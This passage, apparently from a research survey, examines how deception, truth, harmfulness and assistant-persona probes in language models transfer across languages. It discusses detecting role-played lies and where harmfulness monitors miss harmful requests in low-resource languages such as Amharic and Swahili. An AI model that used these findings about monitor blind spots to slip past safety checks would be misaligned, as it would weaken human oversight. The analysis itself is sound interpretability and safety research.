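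The lying prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma repeated the test with filler added to the honest prompts to match the lengths, and the AUROC stayed at 1.000. But the fictional game still appeared only in the lying prompts, so a probe that detected role-play in any language would score just as well. *Rift* acknowledges this problem for a similar test across topics, in which a probe trained on geography and applied to science scored at least 0.965 at every layer. A probe that scores this well even at the earliest layers, before the model has done much processing of the facts, is probably detecting something simpler than deception.

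*Rift* also reports that, within a model family, probes trained on role-play lies and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, had an average AUROC of 0.873. AUROC fell more when the kind of lie changed than when the language changed. Adding the deception direction to honest runs produced no coherent lies in eight attempts. The cross-language result shows that a 1.5-billion-parameter model represents this particular contrast similarly in five languages, but it is weak evidence that a probe would catch a Russian lie told in another setting.

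### What the successes have in common

Most of the successful transfers are to languages with plenty of text on the web. Of the languages where transfer succeeded, Hindi and Hebrew probably have the least web text, and none of the clear successes involves a language with as little as Hausa or Yoruba. But language alone cannot explain which transfers succeed, because English directions worked in Hindi for negation, while Datta and colleagues found poor transfer from English for hallucination in a set of languages that included Hindi.

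Negation usually has an explicit marker, and researchers can write pairs of sentences that differ only in that marker. Whether an answer is false, by contrast, depends on the question, the model's knowledge and the facts, and even native detectors often score below 0.8. Models plausibly share simple, frequent concepts across languages more fully than complicated ones.

However, the measurements may explain part of the contrast. Under the normal model from the previous section, a native AUROC of 0.745 would fall to about 0.63 if the English probe kept only half the signal, close to the average of 0.626 that Alansari and colleagues found. The same loss would barely lower the score for a cleanly separated concept. To compare concepts fairly, researchers would need to report the distance between the class means relative to the noise, or make the easy tests harder.

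### Early, middle and late layers

The early layers mostly handle the particular words and scripts of the input, so English probes should transfer badly there. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) reports that probes for whether a model knows the answer to a question transfer poorly in the bottom layers, and that languages share a space in the middle and upper-middle layers. This fits Ravisankar and colleagues' finding that activations in other languages are most similar to English ones in the middle layers.

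Negation transfers at earlier layers than this account suggests. When Nguyen and colleagues steered one layer at a time, directions from other languages worked about as well at each layer as the target language's own, and both were effective from the early layers to the middle in most models. The SAE feature that worked in Gemma 3 4B was at layer 4. Steering is a poor test of the later layers, because a vector added near the end has few layers left in which to affect the output.

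In *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained native probes, each in the language it was tested on, instead of transferring probes from English. They did this at every layer in 16 languages, using five Qwen and Gemma models with at most 7 billion parameters. The texts were true and false statements about cities and positive and negative hotel reviews, translated from English with Google Translate. In high-resource languages, accuracy rose with depth, reaching its highest level for the city statements around layer 11. In low-resource languages, it stayed flat or rose only slightly. At the final layer of Gemma 7B, accuracy on the city statements was 0.99 in English, 0.76 in Hindi and 0.54 in Oriya.

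Some scores were far below chance. The Burmese probe for the smallest Qwen model was right on 33% of about 300 test statements, which is too low to be bad luck if half the statements were true. This may have happened because the training data contained one statement about a city and the test data contained another with the opposite truth value. A probe that had memorised the label for each city, instead of learning to detect truth, would then get the test statement wrong. Whatever the cause, these scores don't reliably measure what the model represents in Burmese.

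Li and colleagues compared the directions of the English and native-language probes but never applied the English probe to another language. For hotel reviews in Qwen 1.8B, the German and French directions had cosines above 0.6 with the English one at most layers. The similarity of high-resource languages to English often peaked in the middle layers. For Tamil, Telugu and Oriya, the cosines were typically below 0.3 at all layers. These low cosines could mean that the direction is rotated far from the English one, or that the native probe learned nothing useful and so points in a roughly random direction. The comparison is therefore informative only where the native probe works.

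Transfer should be harder again in late layers, because Wendler and colleagues saw Llama 2 switch to the words of the output language there. Two studies, one by Datta and colleagues and one by Li and Kim, probed the final layer, and both found large losses in at least some models. Their English probes might have transferred better from the middle layers, though the good Llama results show that the final layer can work well.

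Alansari and colleagues tried to explain why transfer succeeded or failed by examining how activations change from layer to layer. In both English and Arabic, successive layers were very similar until the last few, where the similarity fell sharply. The English and Arabic curves nearly coincided in Phi-4-mini and Ministral and differed most in SILMA, and the researchers attribute the transfer results to these differences. Yet the English detector lost 16 points in Ministral, where the curves matched, and almost nothing in Aya, where they diverged in the middle layers. A model can evidently process two languages in similar ways but represent false answers differently in each.

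### Choosing a layer

The best layer for English may be a poor choice for Thai. English scores are often nearly the same over a wide range of layers, so small differences determine which layer scores highest. Suppose an English-trained probe has an AUROC of 0.97 in English and 0.90 in Thai at layer 12, but 0.98 in English and 0.70 in Thai at layer 28. A researcher with only English data would pick layer 28. English scores show how easily the property can be read in English at each layer, but they don't show whether the two languages represent it alike there.

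The model may also need more layers to build an equivalent representation from Thai text than from English. An English probe at an early layer would then miss the representation in Thai, even if it forms a few layers later.

One apparent solution is to run the English probe at every layer in Thai and report the best result. This inflates the score, because the best of many noisy measurements is usually one that benefited from luck. Suppose the true AUROC in Thai is 0.70 at all 32 layers of a model. With 100 positive and 100 negative test texts, each measured AUROC has a standard error of about 0.037. If the errors at different layers were independent, the highest of the 32 would on average be

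0.70 + 2.07 × 0.037 ≈ 0.78

where 2.07 is the expected maximum of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution. In practice the errors are correlated, since every layer processes the same texts and much of the residual stream carries over from one layer to the next. If the 32 layers amounted to only four independent measurements, the multiplier would be 1.03 and the best score would average 0.74.

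The inflation grows as the test set shrinks. With 25 texts of each kind, the standard error doubles to about 0.074, and the best of just four independent measurements would average 0.78. Low-resource languages tend to have the smallest test sets, so this practice overstates transfer most where transfer is likely to be weakest. Picking the best combination of inputs also inflates scores. SILMA's 0.753 with attention and probability inputs is the highest of seven combinations on the Arabic test set, so it is probably somewhat too high.

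Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the layer before they look at the test language. The grammar probes in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* used layers chosen on English, and Nguyen and colleagues went further by testing on four languages they had not used to make any choice. Choosing the layer on a separate set of labelled Thai texts would also give an unbiased score, but that score would not show how well the probe works for an auditor who has only English data and so could not choose the layer this way.

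If the native probe uses the best layer for Thai while the English probe uses the best layer for English, the performance gap between them reflects differences in both direction and layer. Testing both probes at the same layer isolates the effect of direction. Plotting both at every layer is better still, because it also shows whether the English probe would have worked at another layer.

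## Harmfulness probes and the choice of harmless examples

Chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests in languages with little text on the web. They might fail to recognise the harm, or recognise it and answer anyway. Researchers have used probes to find out which, but have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they tested the probes on different harmless prompts.

### Harm that models detect but do not refuse

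Aziz and colleagues measured refusal rates in 23 languages for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They extended PolyRefuse, a set of harmful requests and ordinary instructions machine-translated from English, to cover these languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In the low-resource group, Gemma refused 70.3% and Qwen 28.8%. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones.

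To check whether the models' activations encoded the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction at the last token of the prompt, pooling activations from the ten high-resource languages. They chose the layer where removing this direction reduced refusals most. Removing it there cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to almost zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts well above chance in all the low-resource languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages. Under the normal model used earlier, at an AUROC of 0.85 the best threshold would catch 77% of harmful prompts and wrongly flag 23% of harmless ones.

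Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete absence of harmfulness information cannot explain many of the missing refusals. Their results support this modest claim. The paper's title goes further and attributes the failures to action instead of representation.

The direction is averaged over ten languages, including English, which probably helps because averaging cancels part of what is specific to each language. In the earlier example, where the shared and language-specific parts were perpendicular and equally long, the English direction had a cosine of 0.5 with the Thai one. A direction averaged over ten such languages would have a cosine of 1/√(1.1 × 2), or 0.67. The real gain is probably smaller, because eight of the ten languages are European and have a lot in common. Aziz and colleagues compared the pooled direction with an English one only by removing each from the model. Removing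 the pooled direction reduced refusals more in Qwen and Gemma, and about equally in Llama. Someone with only English data might therefore get lower AUROCs than theirs.

Harmful prompts in low-resource languages also scored lower along the pooled direction, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models normally refuse. Lowering the threshold would fully correct this only if scores for harmless prompts had dropped by the same amount, but Aziz and colleagues describe the drop mainly for harmful prompts.

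### Recalibrating the threshold

Aziz and colleagues then kept the pooled direction fixed and set a new threshold for each low-resource language, using a few labelled prompts in that language. One or two harmful examples and an equal number of harmless ones were often enough to improve classification. With so few labels, the pooled direction usually worked better than a direction computed from the target language alone.

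They also built a classifier that uses ten directions instead of one, all derived from the high-resource languages, and used it to control steering. When the classifier flags a prompt, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. Otherwise, it removes the direction. The table shows how much more often each model refused harmful prompts than harmless ones, in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

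| Model | No steering | Classifier trained on high-resource languages | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless target-language examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

With the target-language examples, the models refused 67.2% of harmful requests on average, up from 43.9%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from about 10% to 12.7%. In Llama, the classifier made results worse without target-language examples, so calibration on high-resource languages isn't always enough. The target-language examples were also used to train the classifier, so the gains from adding them do not come from the threshold alone.

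The remaining failures differed between models. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts given to Qwen, but the model still answered well over half of the flagged prompts after the system added the direction. At least by this classifier's standard, these were failures to act on harmfulness that had been detected. In Gemma, by contrast, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse.

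### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

All of these results depend on which prompts counted as harmless. PolyRefuse takes them from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that mostly differ from harmful requests in topic and wording. Researchers call such examples easy negatives. A probe could separate them from harmful requests by detecting dangerous topics or writing style, without detecting whether the request is harmful.

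Aziz and colleagues varied the harmful prompts, testing their classifiers on jailbreak prompts translated by native speakers and on Indonesian prompts that native speakers had written or edited. The best Gemma classifiers' accuracy, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, was 93% on the first set and 90% on the second. But the harmless prompts still came from PolyRefuse, so that side of the comparison was as easy as before.

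Balani and Panda changed the harmless prompts. Their easy test paired harmless Alpaca prompts with AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. Their hard test used XSTest, which contains hard negatives (safe requests with alarming wording). They trained logistic-regression probes on English activations at the last prompt token and applied them to machine translations in nine languages. The fourth column of the table shows the distance between the class means relative to the noise, calculated from the AUROCs, as a share of the English distance.

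| Language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Share of English separation kept, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 100% | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 89% | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 85% | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 76% | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 65% | 0.997 | 0.974 |
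| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 64% | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 54% | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 29% | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 29% | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 6% | 0.912 | 0.547 |

On Qwen, transfer looks almost perfect with easy negatives, but with hard negatives the probe is barely better than guessing in Amharic and much weaker in Telugu and Swahili. The converted figures show a more gradual decline than the contrast Balani and Panda emphasise between these languages and the rest. In Hindi, almost half of the separation is gone, although AUROC is only slightly lower than in English (0.931 compared with 0.997). The converted figures are approximate because they assume normal distributions and because a small error in the English AUROC, which is so close to 1, would change all of them.

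Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harmfulness itself degrades in low-resource languages. They found that neither translation quality nor tokenization fully explained the drop. Their conclusion is consistent with *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), which found that harmful prompts in four African languages mostly kept less than 10% of the English refusal signal.

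### Which XSTest prompts counted as harmful

Balani and Panda's description of their hard test is confusing. They say its 200 harmful prompts are safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, and its 250 harmless prompts are the remaining safe ones. If this description were literally correct, the test would contain no harmful prompts.

In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts of ten types, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and made small edits to them to produce 200 clearly unsafe counterparts, such as a question about how to kill a person. There are fewer unsafe prompts because two safe prompts share one counterpart in the four types that concern discrimination and privacy. In the other six types, each safe prompt has its own.

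These counts match Balani and Panda's exactly, and XSTest has no other safe prompts that could have filled the second group. Balani and Panda almost certainly labelled the 200 unsafe prompts as harmful and the 250 safe ones as harmless, and described the first group incorrectly. The English AUROC of 0.997 supports this, because a probe would be very unlikely to separate two arbitrary groups of safe prompts so well. The hard results are therefore usable, although checking the released labels would settle the question.

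### What changed between the easy and hard tests

The two tests differed in their harmful prompts as well as their harmless ones, with the harmful prompts coming from AdvBench in the easier test and XSTest in the harder one. For each test, Balani and Panda trained a separate English probe and chose its layer, so the table does not show one probe failing as the test gets harder. They don't report how the probe trained on the easy prompts performs on the hard prompts in any language.

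Using a late layer may explain some of the drop, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. On Qwen, the best English layer was 13 of 28 for the easy test and 23 for the hard one, and English probes may transfer less well that late in a model. But Aya's hard probe was at layer 20 of 32, closer to the middle, and it lost about as much in the low-resource languages.

Aya's easy probe scored nearly perfectly at layer 3. Such a high score at so early a layer suggests that the prompts could be separated by something simpler than the meaning of the request.

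The most important omission in Balani and Panda's study is a native probe, meaning one trained on prompts in the target language. Without one, the English probe's 0.561 in Amharic could reflect either a weak harmfulness signal or a signal that lies along a different direction. The result shows that the English probe fails on these translated prompts, but not that the representation has degraded.

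### Surface cues in English probes

Studies of English alone show that simple cues can easily produce a high score. In the copies of AdvBench and Alpaca used by Llorente-Saguer (2026) in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the final punctuation mark alone separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training any probes. Neither Aziz and colleagues nor Balani and Panda report removing it, and translation often preserves a final full stop. The cue would be weaker in PolyRefuse, which takes its harmful prompts from three sources. Balani and Panda checked prompt length, which gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy test and 0.534 on the hard one.

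Word choice is another strong cue. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that a classifier that used only word counts came close to the accuracy of probes on several pairs of harmful and harmless datasets. They then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to make their content harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes mostly classified the prompts correctly. Some of the replacements made little sense, which may have contributed to the errors, but the improvement after rephrasing suggests that the probes relied heavily on how the requests were phrased.

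*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports the closest English equivalent to the cross-lingual dispute. Schwarz trained difference-of-means probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in five models, then applied them unchanged to 70 matched pairs. Each pair contains a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on a broad test to 0.701–0.860 on the matched pairs. With the original thresholds, the probes flagged at least 94% of harmful requests but also 69–99% of legitimate ones. Even after Schwarz chose new thresholds on matched pairs, the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates was 23–33%.

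Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs in three models, and they scored 0.980 to 0.995 on unseen pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the probes trained on easy negatives had not learned it. An English probe can fail on hard negatives even when the model represents the relevant information, so a similar failure in Amharic does not show that the information is missing.

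Matched pairs don't remove every cue either. Classifiers trained on the wording of Schwarz's pairs, with no access to the probed models, scored between 0.908 and 0.955 on other pairs from the same set. Balani and Panda's hard English probe may likewise have learned cues that depend on English wording and disappear in translation. This probably doesn't fully explain the drop in Amharic, because the same probe scored 0.981 in Vietnamese.

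XSTest's safe prompts are not always hard for probes to classify, either. Schwarz's probes wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of them, while Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. The training data and thresholds differed, and the format of the prompts may also have mattered. All XSTest prompts are questions, while AdvBench consists of instructions, so a probe that has partly learned AdvBench's style would flag almost none of XSTest. In Schwarz's tests, classifiers using only word or character frequencies separated AdvBench from XSTest's safe prompts with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987. XSTest is a demanding test of a probe only when the harmful prompts also come from XSTest.

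### A weak signal that still supports a threshold

On Qwen2.5 7B in Amharic, Aziz and colleagues' classifier flagged most harmful prompts, while Balani and Panda's hard probe scored 0.561. These results are compatible if the model detects that a prompt concerns something dangerous but represents the exact request poorly or along another direction. Recognising a few words may be enough to tell a request about explosives from one about cooking, but telling a safe use of "kill" from an unsafe one requires understanding how the words fit together.

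Steering doesn't show which of these the direction captures. A difference between AdvBench-style prompts and Alpaca prompts can combine a component that triggers refusal with components for topic and style. Removing the whole direction would then stop refusals even if topic and style accounted for most of the separation between the two sets. Adding the direction is no better evidence that the model recognizes harmfulness, because adding a refusal direction can also make models refuse harmless prompts, as Llorente-Saguer notes.

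Balani and Panda acknowledge that a weak representation can still support a useful threshold. Its usefulness depends on the harmless prompts and on how many false alarms are acceptable. If scores are normally distributed, the hard AUROC of 0.786 in Swahili would let a threshold catch 71% of harmful prompts while flagging 29% of harmless ones. That could help a system that gives flagged prompts a second check. If only 1% of harmless prompts may be flagged, the threshold would catch about 11% of harmful ones, compared with 94% in English by the same calculation. In Amharic, even the best threshold would catch only 54% of harmful prompts and would flag 46% of harmless ones.

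Aziz and colleagues' recalibration therefore improves the classifier on traffic made up mainly of harmful requests and ordinary instructions. It is not evidence that the classifier can handle a nurse's question about overdoses or a security researcher's question about malware. A handful of examples is also too few to set a strict false-alarm rate, since estimating a rate of 1% takes at least several hundred harmless prompts.

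Aziz and colleagues have the better evidence on the narrower question of whether any usable signal survives in low-resource languages, but Balani and Panda are right that easy negatives cannot show that the representation is intact. Neither group has shown how well these models represent harmfulness in Amharic or Swahili.

### An experiment that could decide

The most informative next step would be to train native probes on the Amharic, Swahili and Telugu versions of XSTest and compare them with the English probe at the same layers. This would take little extra work, because Balani and Panda already have activations for every prompt, layer and language. If the native probes scored well, that would suggest a rotation. If they also failed, it would help to ask the model in Amharic whether each prompt is harmful and have native speakers label the same text, to distinguish a poor representation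 from a poor translation.

Each XSTest pair would have to go entirely into the training data or entirely into the test data, as in Schwarz's experiments. If pairs were split, a native probe could score below chance by memorising labels, as may have happened with the Burmese truth probe.

To isolate the effect of the harmless prompts, researchers should also keep the harmful prompts and the layer fixed. They should train one English probe on easy negatives and another on hard ones, then test both probes on both kinds of negatives in every language. If the probe trained on easy negatives did as badly on hard English negatives as on their Amharic versions, the problem would lie in its training data.

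Better test data is becoming available. *AfriGuard* (2026) provides safe and unsafe prompts written for the same scenarios and translated into African languages. Annotators checked that the translations preserve the meaning and the safe or unsafe intent. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) provides harmless prompts from minimal pairs in many languages, including Amharic. Repeating the few-example recalibration on such data, and reporting both missed harmful requests and false alarms, would show whether the remaining signal is strong enough for a monitor.

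## Directions extracted separately in each language

An English probe can score poorly in Thai because the Thai signal is weaker or because it points in another direction, and the probe's AUROC does not distinguish between the two. Researchers can investigate which explanation applies by extracting the same concept's direction separately in each language and comparing the directions' angles and lengths. This works only if the contrasting texts used to extract the directions differ in the same way in every language. Otherwise the directions will differ even if the model represents the concept identically.

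### Parallel refusal directions

The best-known comparison, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found that refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were approximately parallel across languages, although it shows the cosines only as heatmaps. The study used the original version of PolyRefuse, which covers 14 languages, and computed each direction as the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. English refusal directions also affected refusals in the other languages, as one would expect if the directions are parallel.

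"Safety-aligned" languages are those in which the models reliably refuse harmful requests. Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues removed the harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language. This filtering gives a cleaner refusal direction, but in some languages it leaves an unusual set of prompts. Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, so its Yoruba direction was probably computed from a minority of them. Parallel directions therefore suggest that a model represents refusal similarly in different languages when it does refuse, but they don't show that it recognises harm equally often in each.

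Parallel directions can also separate the two classes to different degrees. Wang and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means overlapping ones. In Llama, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. They think this weaker separation explains why models refuse less often outside English. However, the score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, even though Llama complied with just 3.5% of harmful German requests. The silhouette score may predict refusals poorly because it depends on distances in every direction, including those unrelated to harm.

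### The assistant persona in 31 languages

The assistant persona varies much more. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Daniel Yoo, Naama Rozen and Evan Harris adapted a method from *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They took Qwen3-32B's mean activation when it answered questions normally and subtracted its mean activation when it played roles such as a soldier or a shaman. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the 30 roles and 50 questions into 30 languages, and a second model discarded responses in which Qwen did not fully play the role.

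At Qwen's middle layer, the cosine similarity between each language's direction and the English direction averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Languages with a larger share of Common Crawl pages tended to have higher similarity, with a correlation of 0.774. The pattern also appeared in Gemma 2 27B, with a correlation of 0.834, and more weakly in Llama 3.3 70B, with a correlation of 0.482.

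The directions were also longer in languages with more web text, with a correlation of 0.904, partly because activations as a whole tend to be longer in those languages. When Yoo and colleagues divided each direction's length by the average length of the language's activations, the correlation fell to 0.820. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* reports that in some layers, activations in low-resource languages vary more unevenly across directions, so even the adjusted length is a poor guide to signal relative to noise.

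Chinese is the clear exception to the trend. Its web share is among the largest of the 31 languages, but its direction had a cosine of only 0.621 with the English direction. Its average cosine with the other non-English languages was 0.509, while those languages averaged 0.785 with one another. The Chinese direction was also the longest, at 28.25 compared with 23.17 for English. The extra length partly offsets the low cosine, so the distance between the default and role-playing states in Chinese, measured along the English direction, is 76% of the English distance (0.621 × 28.25 / 23.17).

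Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese persona places more weight on following rules, since Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese. This is speculative, because most of the 50 questions are about everyday matters such as friendship and happiness, so training on political topics would have to have changed the persona much more broadly. Whatever the explanation, a language's direction may not be close to the English one even when the language has plentiful web text.

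### Correcting a cosine for noise

Random error in the extracted directions lowers the cosine between them, and repeating the extraction in the same language shows how much. Yoo and colleagues found a cosine of 0.969 between two independent English extractions and 0.886 between two Swahili ones.

Suppose each extraction gives the true direction a plus a random error e. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the true directions. They make the extracted directions longer but add almost nothing to the product of two of them. The expected cosine between two extractions in the same language is then

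R = |a|² / (|a|² + |e|²)

and the cosine between the English and Swahili extractions is

observed cosine = true cosine × √(R_en × R_sw)

Dividing by the square root gives an estimate of the true cosine:

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41

If the true English and Swahili directions were identical, noise would have lowered their cosine only to about 0.93, so random error explains very little of the difference between them. For Spanish, the corrected cosine would be 0.94 if Spanish extractions agree with each other as closely as English ones do, and 0.98 if they agree only as closely as Swahili ones do.

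Charles Spearman introduced this correction for correlations in 1904. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, show that it becomes unreliable when the agreement between repeated measurements is close to zero, because it then divides by a small and uncertain number. In their test on image data, it produced impossible correlations above 1 in 70 of 100 classes. An agreement of 0.886 is far from zero, but agreement could be close to zero for the truth and sentiment probes that Li and colleagues trained in Tamil, Telugu and Oriya. A cosine of 0.2 between English and Tamil would become 0.22 if repeated probes agreed at 0.9 in both languages. If they agreed at 0.9 in English but only 0.1 in Tamil, it would become 0.67, and a small error in the 0.1 would change that result considerably.

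The correction also assumes that the errors are independent. If GPT-5.6 Sol translated a question badly and both Swahili extractions used it, the mistake would make them agree better without making either more accurate. The true cosine with English could then be higher than 0.41. But the English and Swahili extractions use the same roles and questions, and any peculiarities of these would make the two directions look more alike. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows this second effect with emotion directions in a speech model. About a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions disappeared when the recordings came from different speakers.

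That study also shows why a cosine needs both a lower and an upper reference point. Between separate speakers, the two directions for anger had a cosine of 0.65, while the directions for anger and surprise had a cosine of 0.60. A cosine of 0.6 between languages would mean little if unrelated concepts reached the same value. For the assistant persona, comparing the English direction with Swahili directions for other personas would provide the lower reference point.

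### Effects of the method and the concept

Yoo and colleagues repeated the comparison with another extraction method that contrasts the assistant with only five characters, chosen from those least like it. The table shows average cosines by resource tier.

| Resource tier | With English, original method | With English, second method | Between the two methods in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
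| High | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.771 |
| Medium | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.737 |
| Low | 0.577 | 0.713 | 0.596 |

Both methods put the tiers in the same order, which supports the link with web text, but the cosines are noticeably higher with the second method. Changing the method altered the direction more than changing the language did in high-resource languages, and about as much in low-resource languages. A figure such as 0.378 for English and Swahili personas therefore depends on how the assistant is contrasted with other characters.

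Sentiment directions seem to differ much less between languages. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares each language's sentiment direction with one pooled from several languages. The cosine for Javanese was 0.937 in a Qwen 3 model and 0.970 in a Llama 3.2 model. The low-resource languages in Yoo and colleagues' study, which include Javanese, averaged 0.577. Using a pooled direction raises the cosine somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Positive and negative sentiment may be easier to contrast consistently than an assistant and a set of fictional characters.

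### An English threshold in other languages

*The Assistant Axis* proposes using the persona direction to keep a model in its usual role. If an activation's projection onto the direction falls below a threshold, the method raises it to the threshold. The threshold is the 25th percentile of projections on an English calibration set. Yoo and colleagues compared each language's default state with this threshold, averaging over the eight layers the method uses in Qwen3-32B.

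The model's default state was above the threshold only in English. In the other 30 languages it was below, and it tended to be further below in languages with less web text. In those 30 languages, the system would alter the model's ordinary answers as if the model were drifting into another character.

Yoo and colleagues interpret the low projections as a sign that the model's default state in low-resource languages is closer to role-playing. The projections alone don't establish this, because they also include the language offset. In the notation used earlier, a default state projects onto the English direction w at

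w·m + w·o_ℓ + w·d_ℓ

where d_ℓ is now half the assistant direction in language ℓ. A low value can come from the last term, which is smaller if the direction is shorter or rotated. It can also come from the offset term, which lowers the default and role-playing states equally and has nothing to do with the persona. Projecting both states in each language would separate the two explanations. Either way, the English threshold does not work in these languages, and an auditor who tested it only in English would not notice.

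### Harmful prompts in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues report the least similar directions, for harmful prompts in Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They translated Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that models should refuse. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of each question adapted to local usage and culture.

For each language, Oppong and colleagues computed a difference-of-means direction between harmful and safe prompts at layer 16. They then calculated how much of the English direction r_en the other language's direction r_ℓ retained:

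retained share = (r_en·r_ℓ) / (r_en·r_en) = cosine × |r_ℓ| / |r_en|

The retained share combines angle and length. A negative value means the two directions are more than 90 degrees apart. In each table cell, the first number is for literal translations and the second is for culturally adapted prompts.

| Language | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
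| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Every value is below 10% except those for Swahili in Llama, where the cosine was 0.46 and the Swahili direction was 59% as long as the English one. Oppong and colleagues provide only plots for a fourth model, AfriqueQwen 8B, which had further training on African languages. The plots show prompts in the African languages mostly forming clusters separate from the harmful English prompts.

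Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training does not reliably carry over to these languages at the level of representations. The main weakness in this conclusion is the choice of safe prompts. The English ones came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and those in the other African languages from collections of general instructions. Each direction therefore reflects differences in topic and style between its safe and harmful prompts, as well as any difference in harmfulness.

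Such a mismatch can hide a shared direction. Suppose a model represents harm identically in English and Twi, but the mismatch adds to each language's direction an unrelated component three times as long as the harm component. If the two added components are perpendicular to each other and to the harm component, the cosine between the two directions is only 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1.

The mismatch cannot explain all of the variation. The same Swahili and English prompts gave directions with a cosine of 0.46 in Llama and −0.15 in Mistral. The Hausa and Swahili safe prompts came from the same multilingual collection, yet in Llama only the Swahili direction matched the English one well. Repeating the extraction with the same safe prompts translated into every language would show how much of the difference from English remains without the mismatch.

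Cultural adaptation changed the results only slightly. The retained share was lower for the adapted prompts in Hausa and Twi in all three models, but by at most 3.2 percentage points, and Oppong and colleagues don't report how much the share would vary between samples. Directions from the literal and adapted prompts had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence that the two versions have closely related meanings, but they subtracted the same safe mean from both, so anything unusual about the safe prompts contributes equally to the two directions and raises the cosine. Some adaptations were also very small. In one Swahili pair about opening a fake bank account, only the word for "fake" changed.

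### Why a probe can work despite a low cosine

As the earlier 60-degree example showed, a probe can still work after a large rotation if the two classes are far enough apart. If the directions are equally long and the noise is the same in every direction, an AUROC of 0.85 requires a cosine of at least 0.18 when the class means are 8 standard deviations apart, 0.37 when they are 4 apart, and 0.73 when they are 2 apart.

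Unequal noise across dimensions can make the cosine even more misleading. Suppose the English class means differ by 1 along a quiet dimension and by 2 along a noisy one, where the noise has standard deviations of 0.2 and 5 respectively. In Thai, the differences are 1 and −2. The cosine between the two directions is (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6, so they are largely opposed.

With normally distributed noise and enough data, logistic regression on the English examples approaches weights proportional to the difference between the class means in each dimension divided by that dimension's noise variance, here 25 and 0.08. The probe's average scores for the two classes are then 25 × 1 + 0.08 × 2 = 25.16 apart in English and 25 × 1 − 0.08 × 2 = 24.84 apart in Thai. The English probe keeps 99% of its separation in Thai because it gives very little weight to the second dimension, where the class difference has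 opposite signs in the two languages.

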